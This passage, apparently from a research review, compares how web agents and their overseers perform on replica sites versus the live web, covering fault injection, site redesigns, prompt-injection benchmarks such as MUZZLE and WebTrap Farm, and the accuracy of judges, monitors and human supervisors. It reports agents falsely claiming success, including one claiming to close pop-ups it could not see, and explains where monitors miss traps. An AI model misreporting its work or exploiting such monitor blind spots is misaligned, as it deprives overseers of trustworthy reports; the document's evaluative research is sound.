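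They also argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than for robots, provided that the copy faithfully reproduces the original's functions and responses. Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. They base their conclusion on an experiment in which they cloned WebArena's sites, trained agents on the clones and tested the agents on WebArena. Both the clones and WebArena were self-hosted, so the experiment tested transfer from one replica to another.

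Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,856 runs from their WebAnything replicas. After training, the model completed 31 of 91 tasks on REAL, a benchmark of hand-made copies of websites, up from 22. On WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, its success rate rose from 16.4% to 29.7%. The gain was largest for tasks that change something, where its success rate rose from 10.5% to 42.0%.

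The score on tasks that ask for information fell from 20.8% to 12.0% after training. Much of the drop was due to formatting, since the trained model scored 32.3% when the marking ignored answer format. Xie and colleagues rescored only the trained model this way, so it is unclear whether training improved the model's ability to find information.

Their only live test was Odysseys, the benchmark of long tasks across several sites. On 44 of its easier tasks, the average share of requirements met rose from 19.7% to 26.0%, and complete successes rose from two to four. They then trained the model on similar numbers of runs from each of three replica collections and tested it on 189 Odysseys tasks. WebAnything's data gave the best partial scores, but the model fully completed only one task with it and none with data from WebHarbor or VeriEnv. These results all suggest that training on replicas transfers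 to live sites, but four complete successes are very little evidence.

### The harness can matter more than the setting

An experimenter who changes the harness between the replica and the live web can easily mistake its effect for that of the setting. *WebHarbor* ran four models on its 306-task test set with two harnesses. One let the model operate a browser from screenshots. The other was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with browser tools added. These are the shares that the verifier passed:

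| Model | Browser harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 36.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 83.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored 52.8 points higher after a change of harness, nearly three times the largest difference between replica and live scores in the four-agent comparison. Qwen3.6 beat GPT-5.5 with the first harness and lost to it with the second. Both columns come from the same replicas, so agents' ranking can change even when the sites stay the same.

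The harness also affects how far an agent's own account can be trusted, since the gap that Emelyanov and colleagues found between claimed and logged success varied with the harness. A monitor that relies partly on agents' reports could therefore look better or worse on the same site depending on the harness.

The strongest models are also close to the maximum score on replica tests. *WebHarbor* says GPT-6 Astra exceeds 95% on both of its measures, but in its table only the judge's scores, 95.4% and 95.7%, are above that mark. Two agents with similar scores near the top of a replica test can still differ widely on live sites. A test this easy also leaves few failures for a monitor or a person to catch, so an oversight experiment would need far more runs, harder tasks or a weaker agent.

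How the project chose its test tasks may contribute to this. It ran candidate tasks with five models and kept only the tasks on which the verifier and a judge agreed for most runs. This makes the scores more reliable, but it probably removes ambiguous tasks, which are common on real sites and are also hard for supervisors.

### Paired verdicts in a smart home

Total scores don't show how often an agent that passes a task on a replica would fail it on the real site. The larger Qwen model scored 76.4% on replicas and 66.4% live. If the tasks were identical, between 13% and 44% of its replica passes failed live. The share would be 13% (10 ÷ 76.4) if every live success was also a replica success, and 44% (33.6 ÷ 76.4) if every live failure was a replica pass. Someone deciding whether a replica test is enough to approve an agent would have to match the runs task by task to learn which figure is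 closer.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did this for agents and fixed scripts that control a home. They ran the same scenarios in a smart-home simulator and in a real home, and used a camera to check the lights. The camera first had to show that it could tell on from off, and a trial without reliable evidence counted as an abstention instead of an agreement. Their main measure is the false clearance risk:

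false clearance risk = P(real trial fails | simulated trial passes).

All 240 light trials passed in the simulator. The number of those that failed in the real home depended on how success was defined and when someone checked.

| What had to be true | Failures among 240 cleared trials |
|---|---|
| The light had settled in the right state | 0 |
| The software reported the right state at the time of the check | 20 |
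| The camera saw the right state at the time of the check | 42 |
| The command had finished at the time of the check | 240 |

In one set of five trials, a light was checked a tenth of a second after an instruction to switch it off. The camera showed the light still on every time, although the software usually reported it as off. These failures were brief and harmless, but an agent that acts on the report could take its next step too early. Similarly, a web shop might confirm an order before the payment has cleared. A replica that updates its database instantly would never expose the agent, or a monitor that reads the confirmation, to this mismatch.

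The failure rate also depended on the installation. In an office and a second home, where the systems waited for a device to confirm a command before reporting it, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in the reported or settled states. The cameras there weren't precise enough to check for the brief failures.

They could predict some failures in the first home. A risk profile, fixed in advance from earlier measurements, beat a simpler baseline in all 11 later sessions on a combination of sensor and lamp for which it had no physical measurements. But a lookup table of each device's past delays beat the profile in seven of the last eight sessions, which had controlled lighting. The predictions also started from verdicts from running the home's real control software with virtual devices, so they don't show that the simulator's own verdicts can be corrected the same way.

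A second simulator did not help find the failures. It never disagreed with the first on trials both could assess, and the real home exposed the same kinds of failure in both. Requiring both simulators to pass a trial lowered the camera-based false clearance risk from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to assess a quarter of the trials. Two replicas of a shop could likewise agree and both be wrong if they confirm every payment immediately.

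## Experiments that add faults, changes and hostile content

Replicas usually load every page and confirm every payment at once, and they contain nobody who wants to mislead the agent. An experimenter can add one of these missing conditions, keep the task the same and measure how the results change. For a success rate, the measure is

effect = P(success | altered site) − P(success | unaltered site).

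If an agent buys the right kettle in 60% of runs on a normal replica and in 45% when a pop-up covers the results, the pop-up lowers its success rate by 15 percentage points. This comparison identifies a cause more reliably than the paired runs on replicas and live sites, in which the tasks, the marking and the sites often changed together. But the experimenter decides what to add and how often, so the measured effect may be a poor estimate of the same condition's effect on the live web.

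### Failed connections and slow scripts

*WAREX*, the proxy that delays or replaces a site's replies to an agent, needs no changes to the agent or the site. Because browsers encrypt their traffic, the proxy keeps separate encrypted connections to the browser and the site, which lets it rewrite replies as it passes them on. The user chooses which addresses to disturb and when, such as on the first visit to a page, on every third visit or at random.

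The main experiment uses three faults. A network error withholds a page for ten seconds and shows an error page instead. A server error returns code 500, a general message that the site had a problem. A script delay delays some of a page's JavaScript for ten seconds, so buttons are missing or do nothing. A person would normally refresh the page after any of these.

The researchers ran an existing agent on each of three benchmarks, using GPT-4o as the model. The success rates for the first two faults were as follows.

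| Benchmark | Tasks | No fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (replica) | 660 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL (replica) | 112 | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager (live) | 643 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

Scores stayed about the same when traffic went through the proxy without a fault, so the proxy itself did not cause the drops. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably recover more often, so the table is better evidence that an ordinary fault can ruin a run than of how often this happens now.

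The harness explains part of the difference between benchmarks. After an error, the WebVoyager harness sends its agent to Google, which helps when one site is down but not when the whole connection seems to be down. The harness may also determine whether errors shorten or lengthen a run. *WAREX* suggests that developers could treat unusually short runs as a sign of technical failure. On WebArena's replica sites, network errors did cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, so a monitor that flagged short runs would have caught these failures. On WebVoyager's live sites, the errors lengthened the average run from 17.1 steps to 24.4, so the same monitor would have missed them.

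Telling the agent to refresh after an error raised success on WebArena to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors. On REAL, it changed the number of successful tasks by one or two, up for one fault and down for the other. The WebVoyager result is unclear because the paper's table shows success with server errors rising from 30% to 41%, while its text gives the gain as 0.25%.

The 2026 version of *WAREX* also trains a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of agents recovering from faults. The model's recovery rate improved by 88.9% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%, and only the second would make an agent dependable.

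The same number of script delays can be a milder fault on a live site than on a replica, which is a problem for experiments that try to apply the same fault to both. Delaying five requests per task lowered scores more on the replica sites of WebArena and REAL than on the live sites of WebVoyager, where the score hardly changed. *WAREX* attributes this to live pages loading so many scripts that five delays affect only a small part of each page.

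### How often a run meets a fault

Suppose that 2% of page loads fail, independently of one another, and that a task needs 30 loads. The chance that a run meets no fault is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55,

so about 45% of runs meet at least one. A fault rate that a person would barely notice therefore affects nearly half of the agent's runs.

The damage depends on how often the agent recovers. If *s* is its success rate without faults, *f* the share of loads that fail, *r* the chance of recovering from a fault and *n* the number of loads, then

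success rate = *s* × (1 − *f*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time without faults, the formula gives these rates.

| Loads that fail | Never recovers | Recovers half the time | Recovers 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| 2% | 33% | 44% | 57% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 52% |

A fault experiment on a replica can estimate *r*, because the experimenter knows when each fault occurred and can see whether the agent continued. Estimating *f* requires records of live browsing. *WAREX* bases its choice of faults on studies of web failures from 2005 to 2011, and lets the user set how often they occur.

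The assumption that faults are independent is also too simple, because real faults tend to cluster. A site that is down for ten minutes fails on every load during that time. With clustered faults, many runs would have none, and in the others, refreshing the page would not help. Spreading the same number of faults evenly would affect too many runs and make each fault too easy to overcome.

Refreshing can also do harm. Suppose an agent places its kettle order, the shop records it, and a fault replaces the confirmation page with an error. If the agent submits the order again, it buys two kettles. On a replica, the experimenter can see the second order in the database and test whether a supervisor would have stopped it. This makes replicas particularly useful for studying faults that occur just after an irreversible step, although most published scores only record whether the agent finished its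 task.

### Pop-ups, consent dialogs and delays

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks could not be realistic, reproducible and easy to expand all at once. They claim that WebForge, their system for generating test sites, achieves all three.

WebForge uses four agents. The first plans a task and the second builds a site for it. The third repairs defects and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie consent dialogs and network delays. The fourth follows the planned solution in a browser to check that it works within 50 actions. Of 1,260 planned tasks, 934 passed. Each finished site is a set of files that anyone can open without running a server.

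Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.9% and GPT-5.2 completed 59.5%. Every model faced the pop-ups and delays, so we can't tell from these results how much they lowered the scores. Yuan and colleagues tried leaving out the agent that adds them, but they measured how many generated tasks were solvable, not how well the tested models did. They would need to run the same tasks with and without the noise to isolate its effect.

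WebForge's claims of reproducibility and scale are convincing, but its claim of realism is weaker. Its sites have no server, so they have no other customers and no stock that changes while the agent is deciding. Its shops have tens to hundreds of products. Yuan and colleagues cite another benchmark that ranks three leading models in a similar order as evidence that results transfer. But the order of three models can easily match by chance, and the other benchmark tested GPT-5, not GPT-5.2.

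Only 13 of the 934 tasks are at the highest risk level, which means they involve an irreversible action without an obvious warning. Gemini 3 Pro completed three of these 13 (23%), compared with 80.6% of the low-risk tasks. The riskier tasks also tended to be harder in other ways, so risk alone may not explain the difference. An oversight experiment would need more of the highest-risk tasks, because a supervisor is most valuable for irreversible actions like these, and the system can generate more on request.

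### Six versions of the same site

*TimeWarp* tests permanent changes to sites, rather than temporary ones such as pop-ups, by recreating an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each. The designs are based on archived pages from different periods of the web. The tasks and data are the same in every version, so each of the 231 goals appears six times. The shop has about 1.18 million products, far more than most replica shops.

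The next table gives success rates for two small open models that worked from screenshots with labels on the clickable elements. Versions 1 to 5 run from the oldest design to a modern one with pop-up advertisements, and version 6 is mostly a clean, minimal design.

| Version | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.8% |
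| 5 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 21.0% | 14.5% |

Gemma led on the three older versions and Qwen on the three newer ones. Each version had about 100 test goals, so chance could explain any one of these gaps, but the pattern suggests that even the ranking of agents can depend on a site's design. The same Qwen model's scores varied much less, between 20.4% and 27.8%, when it read the page's code instead. People averaged 97%.

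Training on a single version made this dependence worse. Training on version 1 raised the text model Qwen3-4B's score on that version by one point but lowered its score on version 5 from 18.8% to 9.7%. Training on versions 1 to 5 raised its score on the unseen version 6 from 23.0% to 29.7%. Training on one fixed replica can therefore teach a model habits that fail after a redesign, and training on several designs seems to reduce the problem.

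The designs follow real pages, so this test depends less on the researchers' imagination than tests with invented faults do. But a new version can alter the layout, the code, the search box and the steps needed to finish a task all at once, so the scores don't show which change lowered performance. The models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle the changes better.

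### Changes to one part of a task

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) separate the kinds of change more carefully. They study agents that save procedures from earlier tasks, such as the steps for creating a project, and reuse them later. A saved procedure can fail because the site has a new version or theme, because the page's buttons and code have changed, or because something blocks the agent while it works. They introduced each kind of change on self-hosted copies of GitLab, Magento and the publishing system WordPress, and confirmed by hand that all 355 tasks could still be completed.

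Across four methods of reusing procedures, the average success rate fell from 41.0% without added disturbances to 35.2% with altered page elements and 18.7% with pop-ups that blocked clicks. The average run grew from 8.5 steps to 9.4 with altered elements and 12.0 with pop-ups.

Chen and colleagues applied the pop-ups to both the original and the changed versions of each site, which shows the combined effect of pop-ups and site changes. The results for three of the methods follow.

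| Condition | ASI | AWM | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 53.7% | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| Changed site | 41.8% | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| Original site with blocking pop-ups | 24.4% | 22.5% | 25.5% |
| Changed site with blocking pop-ups | 15.8% | 16.9% | 19.1% |

ASI is the best of the three in the first row and the worst in the last. The fourth method, SkillWeaver, is last in every row. An experimenter who tested only the original site would have chosen ASI, although WALT did better once pop-ups appeared. The gaps in the lower rows are small, so the reversal needs repeating, but it is a good reason not to assume that rankings on clean sites will hold on disturbed ones.

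They also tested an intervention under all the conditions, which is rare in this literature and gives direct evidence of whether its effect transfers between them. The intervention checks which actions the current page allows before the agent chooses one, and uses the same saved procedures as ASI. With GPT-5 mini, it changed ASI's success rate as follows.

| Condition | ASI | With the check | Gain in points |
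|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 52.8% | 56.7% | 3.9 |
| Original site with blocking pop-ups | 26.7% | 33.2% | 6.6 |
| Changed site | 42.8% | 43.3% | 0.5 |
| Changed site with blocking pop-ups | 17.8% | 20.0% | 2.2 |

The check helped in every condition, including the two with altered page elements, but its gain on the undisturbed site almost disappeared after the site changed, even though the tasks, the model and the saved procedures were the same. If an intervention's benefit can vary this much between two replicas of the same software, an estimate from one replica is weak evidence of how much the intervention would help on a live site.

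### Hidden instructions and misleading pages

Faults and redesigns occur whether or not an agent is present, but an attacker can write a page specifically to mislead an agent. Researchers can test such attacks safely on replicas.

An early benchmark, WASP, adds prompt injections to replica sites from VisualWebArena, an extension of WebArena with visual tasks. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) object that WASP's designers chose the page, position and wording of each injection by hand, so the benchmark covers only the attacks they thought of. MUZZLE instead uses a group of agents to search for weaknesses and revise failed attacks. The simulated attacker can do only what an ordinary user could, such as post a comment or run a separate website, and cannot alter the agent or another site's software.

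MUZZLE found 44 successful attacks across four applications, three models and two harnesses. This figure is a count of weaknesses rather than a success rate, so it can't be compared with the percentages from other tests. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another. WebArena's sites don't interact, so Syros and colleagues used connected replicas of services such as email, shops and social networks. Safety tests on isolated replicas therefore miss attacks that depend on moving between services, which agents on the live web do routinely.

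*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the harness contributes. Its test, WebTrap Farm, has 158 tasks with prompt injections, 187 with deceptive page designs, such as misleading pop-ups or preselected options, and 160 with harmful requests from the user. The pages record what an agent clicks or submits, so the same test works for any harness, including commercial products whose internal records are private.

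The next table shows how often agents took the unsafe action. The first six rows are averages over the same seven models, and the last two rows are results for commercial agents with their own models.

| Harness | Prompt injection | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Browser Use (screenshots) | 40.6% | 36.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Browser Use (text) | 35.4% | 37.1% |
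| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% |

For prompt injection, the choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model. Averages ranged from 27.8% to 37.6% across the seven models and from 8.0% to 49.4% across the six open harnesses. Skyvern became far more vulnerable between versions 1.0 and 2.0, so a software update can make a security result out of date even if the model stays the same.

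Which model resists attacks better also depends on the harness. Across all the attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more often than GPT-4o on average, but inside Agent-E, GPT-4o resisted 84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 75%. Someone who tested the two models in a different harness could easily choose the less resistant one for Agent-E.

### Whether the agent resisted or merely failed

An agent can appear safe because it lacks the skill to complete the unsafe action. Wu and colleagues therefore pair every attack with a harmless task that requires the same interaction. If an agent avoids an unsafe download but can download a file when the user asks for one, they count the avoidance as resistance. If it downloads neither file, they exclude the task. Agent-E showed it could perform the interaction in 61% of the tasks, compared with 85% for Skyvern 2.0, so the results would have exaggerated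 Agent-E's lead in safety without this correction.

The correction works only partly if an agent's ability varies from run to run. Suppose an agent never resists attacks but completes any given interaction only 60% of the time, at random. It would fail to carry out 40% of the attacks, then complete the harmless version of 60% of those. The method would record it as resisting 29% of the attacks that count (0.24 ÷ 0.84). Repeating each pair several times would reduce this error.

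The most informative control leaves the trap in place and removes the text that urges the agent into it. In one task, a form for choosing courses includes a field for a credit card number, but nothing on the page tells the agent to fill it in. With SeeAct, agents took the unsafe action in 50.0% of prompt injection tasks without the injected text and 49.4% with it. With the text version of Browser Use, the rates for deceptive designs were 41.3% without the persuasive text and 36.3% with it. The added text did not raise the failure rate in either comparison. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack text sometimes alerts the model in a way that an ordinary-looking form does not.

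Without this control, the injected text would have seemed to cause every failure. The result also matters for monitor design, because a monitor that searches pages for suspicious instructions would find nothing in the plain versions. A monitor that checks whether choosing a course requires a card number would have a better chance of detecting the problem.

Some changes to the harness helped. Agent-E's planner normally receives a summary of the task from another part of the system, which can pass on a page's malicious instructions as if they were the user's. When Wu and colleagues also gave the planner the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks that it stopped rose from 19.4% to 43.6%. They tested this on a sample of 100 attacks with GPT-4o, so the result is stronger evidence that the change helps than that it would help other systems as much.

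### From a test rate to a rate in use

All these percentages assume that the agent has already met a trap. The chance of harm in use also depends on how often agents meet one. Suppose that a share *q* of pages contains an effective injection, that a run visits 30 pages, and that an agent that meets an injection takes the unsafe action 40% of the time. If the pages are independent and a second injection adds no further risk, the share of runs that end in harm is

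0.4 × (1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰).

If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, 0.12% of runs are affected, compared with 10% if one page in 100 does. The same test score is therefore consistent with a minor or a serious risk, and experiments inside a replica cannot show which is right.

The test designers did not try to reproduce how common each attack is. Wu and colleagues included only methods and wording that at least two earlier studies had shown to work, and spread the tasks evenly across types. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it gives a rare attack the same weight as a common one. *WAREX* cites a 2025 report from the browser company Brave that hidden instructions on a page could compromise Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Comet is a released product, so the threat is not confined to replicas, but showing that an attack works does not establish how many pages contain one.

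Counting hostile pages would also be difficult. A random sample of the web would not reflect that agents visit some kinds of page much more than others, or that attackers have good reason to choose pages where agents handle money or private messages. Hidden text meant to influence a search engine or a hiring tool might never affect a shopping agent. A useful survey would therefore have to sample pages that agents actually visit and separate text that is merely addressed to a machine from text that could change what the agent does.

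The choice of attack affects the measured rate as well. In another *WAREX* experiment, a pop-up offered a fake prize during the 112 REAL tasks, and an agent using GPT-4o clicked it in 97% of them. On WebTrap Farm's deceptive designs, GPT-4o took the unsafe action 47% of the time. The sites, harnesses and traps all differed, so neither figure is a general rate at which GPT-4o falls for deceptive pages.

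These tests also tend to define harm as a click, a download or a submitted form. A shop that takes payment for a kettle but never ships it would look normal until after the run had ended. To test whether an agent is cautious about such a shop, a replica needs evidence spread across several sites, such as independent reviews or the age of the business, and few replicas include it.

Experiments that add one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which Skyvern 1.0 filled in a job application that also asked for a credit card number. The agent first refused to enter one. It then missed the confirmation that its application had gone through and kept resubmitting the form. Over the repeated attempts, it treated the card number first as irrelevant and then as necessary, and finally entered it. Neither the deceptive field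 nor the missed confirmation was enough to cause the mistake alone. Ten possible disturbances make 45 pairs to test, and without records from live sites, an experimenter has little basis for deciding which pairs matter.

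## Judges, monitors and human supervisors in the two settings

Agents seem to score lower on live sites than on replicas but keep roughly the same ranking. Their overseers may fare quite differently, because an overseer has to recognise the agent's mistakes, and a new setting can change both the mistakes and the evidence of them. Judges have been studied the most, since researchers can collect runs once and then compare any number of judges' verdicts with those of people.

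### How often judges agree with people

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduces the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web, tests automatic judges on runs by six agents. Its method, WebJudge, gives a model the task's key requirements, the most important screenshots and the list of actions. WebJudge agreed with human reviewers 83.6% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 85.7% with o4-mini. Two other methods agreed with people less as runs got longer. Akkil and colleagues report 20% to 40% disagreement between WebVoyager's automatic judging and a human annotator.

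The figures from controlled settings are in a similar range. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, people marked 120 completed runs. A judge reached the same verdict as they did on 95 runs (79%), though it often saw only a small window of a terminal and had to infer the rest. A verifier that read the applications' internal state, which isn't possible on a live site, agreed with them on 113 (94%).

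Judges also differ in whether they tend to be too strict or too lenient. The WebJudge-style judge that *StructAgent* (2026) used on tasks from Mind2Web agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly failed 14 and wrongly passed seven. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, one judge was too lenient on 79 marking criteria and too strict on 69, while another was too lenient on 188.

On *WebHarbor*'s replicas, the judge and the verifier agreed on 87.0% to 99.6% of runs, depending on the agent. The project had kept only tasks on which the two mostly agreed, so these figures overstate how well the judge matches the verifier in general. They are also hard to interpret without the pass rates. The 99.6% comes from an agent that passed only 1.0% of its runs according to the verifier. A judge that failed every run without reading it would have agreed with the verifier about 99% of the time.

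The number of failed runs that the judge passed is more useful for oversight. *WebHarbor* doesn't report it, but the published rates are enough to estimate it.

| Agent | Passed by verifier | Passed by judge | Agreement | Failed runs that the judge passed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, browser harness | 26.9% | 27.4% | 98.6% | 1% |
| Small replica-trained agent, browser harness | 30.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% | 18% |
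| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 79.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, browser harness | 86.7% | 95.4% | 90.3% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 83.0% | 95.7% | 88.1% | 70% |

Agreement is about 90% in most of these rows, but the judge missed far more of the strong agents' failures. A strong agent's remaining failures may be subtle, such as one overlooked condition in a long task. Or the verifier may have rejected valid solutions that its writer did not foresee, in which case the judge was right to pass them. *WebHarbor* acknowledges that both kinds of error occur. Someone would have to read the disputed runs to find out which is more common.

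Either way, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the agent it is judging. A judge that catches nearly every failure by a weak agent may miss many by a better agent on the same replicas, so an experimenter who tests it only on the weak agent could badly overestimate it.

### Errors in the answer key

Oversight experiments rely on verifiers or people to determine the outcome of each run, and both make mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* compared the official verifiers of five web benchmarks with its experts' labels. The verifiers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one example, an agent correctly named Acadia as the closest national park to Maine's largest city, but the verifier failed the run because the agent answered in a full sentence instead of giving only the park's name.

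Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the verifiers scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o (29.5% to 25.6%), while the experts scored GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%). *OpenComputer*'s verifiers did much better, so the fault lies in particular checks rather than in verifiers generally. Still, an experimenter using a replica can know the outcome only if somebody has checked the verifier against human judgments.

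Human labels need checking too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert re-examined 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had labelled successful, and rejected eight. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a mattress listing with a screenshot from a phone. If a supervisor had correctly objected to that choice, an experiment that relied on the original label would have recorded the objection as a false alarm.

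### The same judges on replicas and live sites

*AgentRewardBench* also comes closest of these studies to directly comparing overseers in the two settings. It ran agents built on four models on tasks from controlled benchmarks (WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and WorkArena++) and from AssistantBench, whose tasks require searching the live web. The same 12 judges evaluated all the runs.

Overall, no judge was right about more than 70% of the runs it marked as successful. The next table compares the results of one GPT-4o-based judge on WebArena and on the live tasks. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

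| | WebArena (replica) | AssistantBench (live) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 310 | 108 |
| Successful, according to experts | 119 | 8 |
| Successful runs that the judge passed | 106 (89%) | 7 (88%) |
| Failed runs that the judge passed | 45 of 191 (24%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Share of the judge's passes that were right | 70% | 78% |

The judge seems to have been much less likely to pass a failed run on the live web than on WebArena. Only 78% of its live passes were correct, but that figure understates the difference because it comes from only nine passes and successes were so rare. If the agents had succeeded as often as they did on WebArena, and the judge's live error rates had stayed the same, about 96% of its passes would have been correct.

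I doubt that live sites make judging easier, though. AssistantBench's tasks were extremely hard for these agents, and a judge can easily mark a run as failed when it ends without an answer. The experts found that the agent had repeated actions in a loop in 50 of the 108 live runs. Results also varied widely among the controlled settings, where the share of correct passes ranged from 63% on VisualWebArena to 95% on WorkArena. The kind of task probably explains more of the variation than whether the site was real.

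The judge's tendency to believe the agent is more likely to carry over. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. This tendency matters more on a live shop, where the experimenter has no orders table to check the claim against.

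### When harmful actions are rare

A judge reads a finished run, but a monitor has to decide whether to interrupt one. Suppose that a monitor catches a share *d* of harmful actions and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful, the share of its alarms that are right is

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This table gives results per 10,000 actions for a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

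| Harmful actions | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in two) | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 100 (one in 100) | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 (one in 1,000) | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The monitor has the same detection and false-alarm rates in every row. Experimenters have good reason to work near the top of the table, because each harmful action they plant gives them more data. Ordinary use is presumably nearer the bottom. People learn to investigate alarms that are right 98% of the time and to dismiss alarms that are right 4% of the time. The benefit of a monitor could therefore disappear on the live web even if both rates transferred perfectly.

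A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions would interrupt about 45% of harmless 30-action runs, if the alarms are independent. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about 0.09% of harmless actions for at least half of its alarms to be right. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,300 harmless actions without a false alarm.

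*AgentRewardBench* provides a measured example, although its judges assessed each run after it had ended. They judged whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. The experts found such actions in 72 of 1,106 runs, or 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of the 72, but it flagged roughly 860 runs in all, and only 7.7% of its flags were correct. Flagging every run would have been correct 6.5% of the time, so the judge's flags provided hardly any information.

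The same judge wrongly flagged about 62% of the harmless runs on WebArena, 87% on the live tasks and 94% on WorkArena++. The WorkArena++ result suggests that long or complicated tasks are at least as likely as the live web to explain why the judge raised more false alarms on the live tasks than on WebArena.

A newer judge had the same problem. *PROBE* (2026), published in October, studies whether tool-using agents comply with policies. Its judge flagged 159 of 207 cases as violations, while human annotators found 42. The judge caught 38 of those 42 and raised 121 false alarms, so about 24% of its alarms were right. The annotators disagreed about only one case, so the policies were clear enough for people to apply. *PROBE*'s main conclusions don't depend on this judge, but a monitor with these error rates would be unusable where violations are rare. If one case in 1,000 were a violation, about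 one alarm in 800 would be right.

Monitors also have to assess individual steps, which seems to be harder than assessing outcomes. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has judges decide, for every step of a desktop run, which part of the task the agent was working on, whether that part was feasible at the time, and whether the agent made progress. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* finds that, in all three settings it compares, its automatic verdicts agree with people's less often on an agent's process than on the outcome. It attributes this to process being more subjective. A model's high agreement with people on finished runs is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do as a monitor.

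An experimenter can measure the false-alarm rate and the detection rate in different settings. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires only harmless actions, so agents can look things up on live sites, where they encounter real pop-ups, layouts and badly labelled products. Measuring the detection rate requires harmful actions, which are much safer on a replica. Combining the two rates still assumes that harmful actions look the same in both settings, but this is a weaker assumption than assuming that everything looks the same.

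### People as supervisors

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited paid participants online to assess agents on the live web. They kept 109 tasks from 98 participants. Each participant typed a task, watched two agents attempt it, voted for the better one or a tie, and marked individual steps as correct or incorrect.

For 25 of the tasks, new participants compared the same pairs of runs. Their majority vote matched the original vote in 63.2% of cases, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 58% for o4-mini. GPT-4o therefore matched the original vote slightly more often than the new participants did, although Anupam and colleagues conclude that there is a sizable gap between models and people. With 25 tasks, such figures typically vary by about 9 points by chance. The 68% also can't be compared with WebJudge's 84%, because these are older models choosing between three options,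 while WebJudge's figure measures agreement about success.

GPT-4o did better when it read only the text record of each run (79%) than when it saw only the animation of the browser (48%). This is a problem because the text includes the agent's own account of its goals and progress, which a monitor should be slow to believe.

Most of the disagreement between people was about ties. When the researchers removed the tie votes, the majority of the remaining votes always matched the original choice. People evidently agreed on which agent was better, but not on how large a difference had to be to count.

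Agreement between human judges probably depends more on clear criteria than on the setting. Individual participants in *BrowserArena* agreed with one another 57.6% of the time. Akkil and colleagues' reviewers, who also judged runs on live websites but had written criteria, agreed 95.9% of the time. On WebArena's replicas, the *AgentRewardBench* experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

One of the five models in *BrowserArena*, DeepSeek-R1, could not see screenshots. It consistently misled users by claiming to have closed pop-up banners that it could not identify. It also came first in the participants' ranking, but that ranking is uncertain because it rests on 109 votes spread over five models, and there is no evidence that the false reports won any votes. A supervisor who relies on the agent's summary would not detect these false reports, and they would not have occurred on a replica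 without pop-ups.

In *BrowserArena* the agents worked in the platform's browsers, not in the participants' accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often missed silent flaws, but their study was about writing software rather than spending money on a website.

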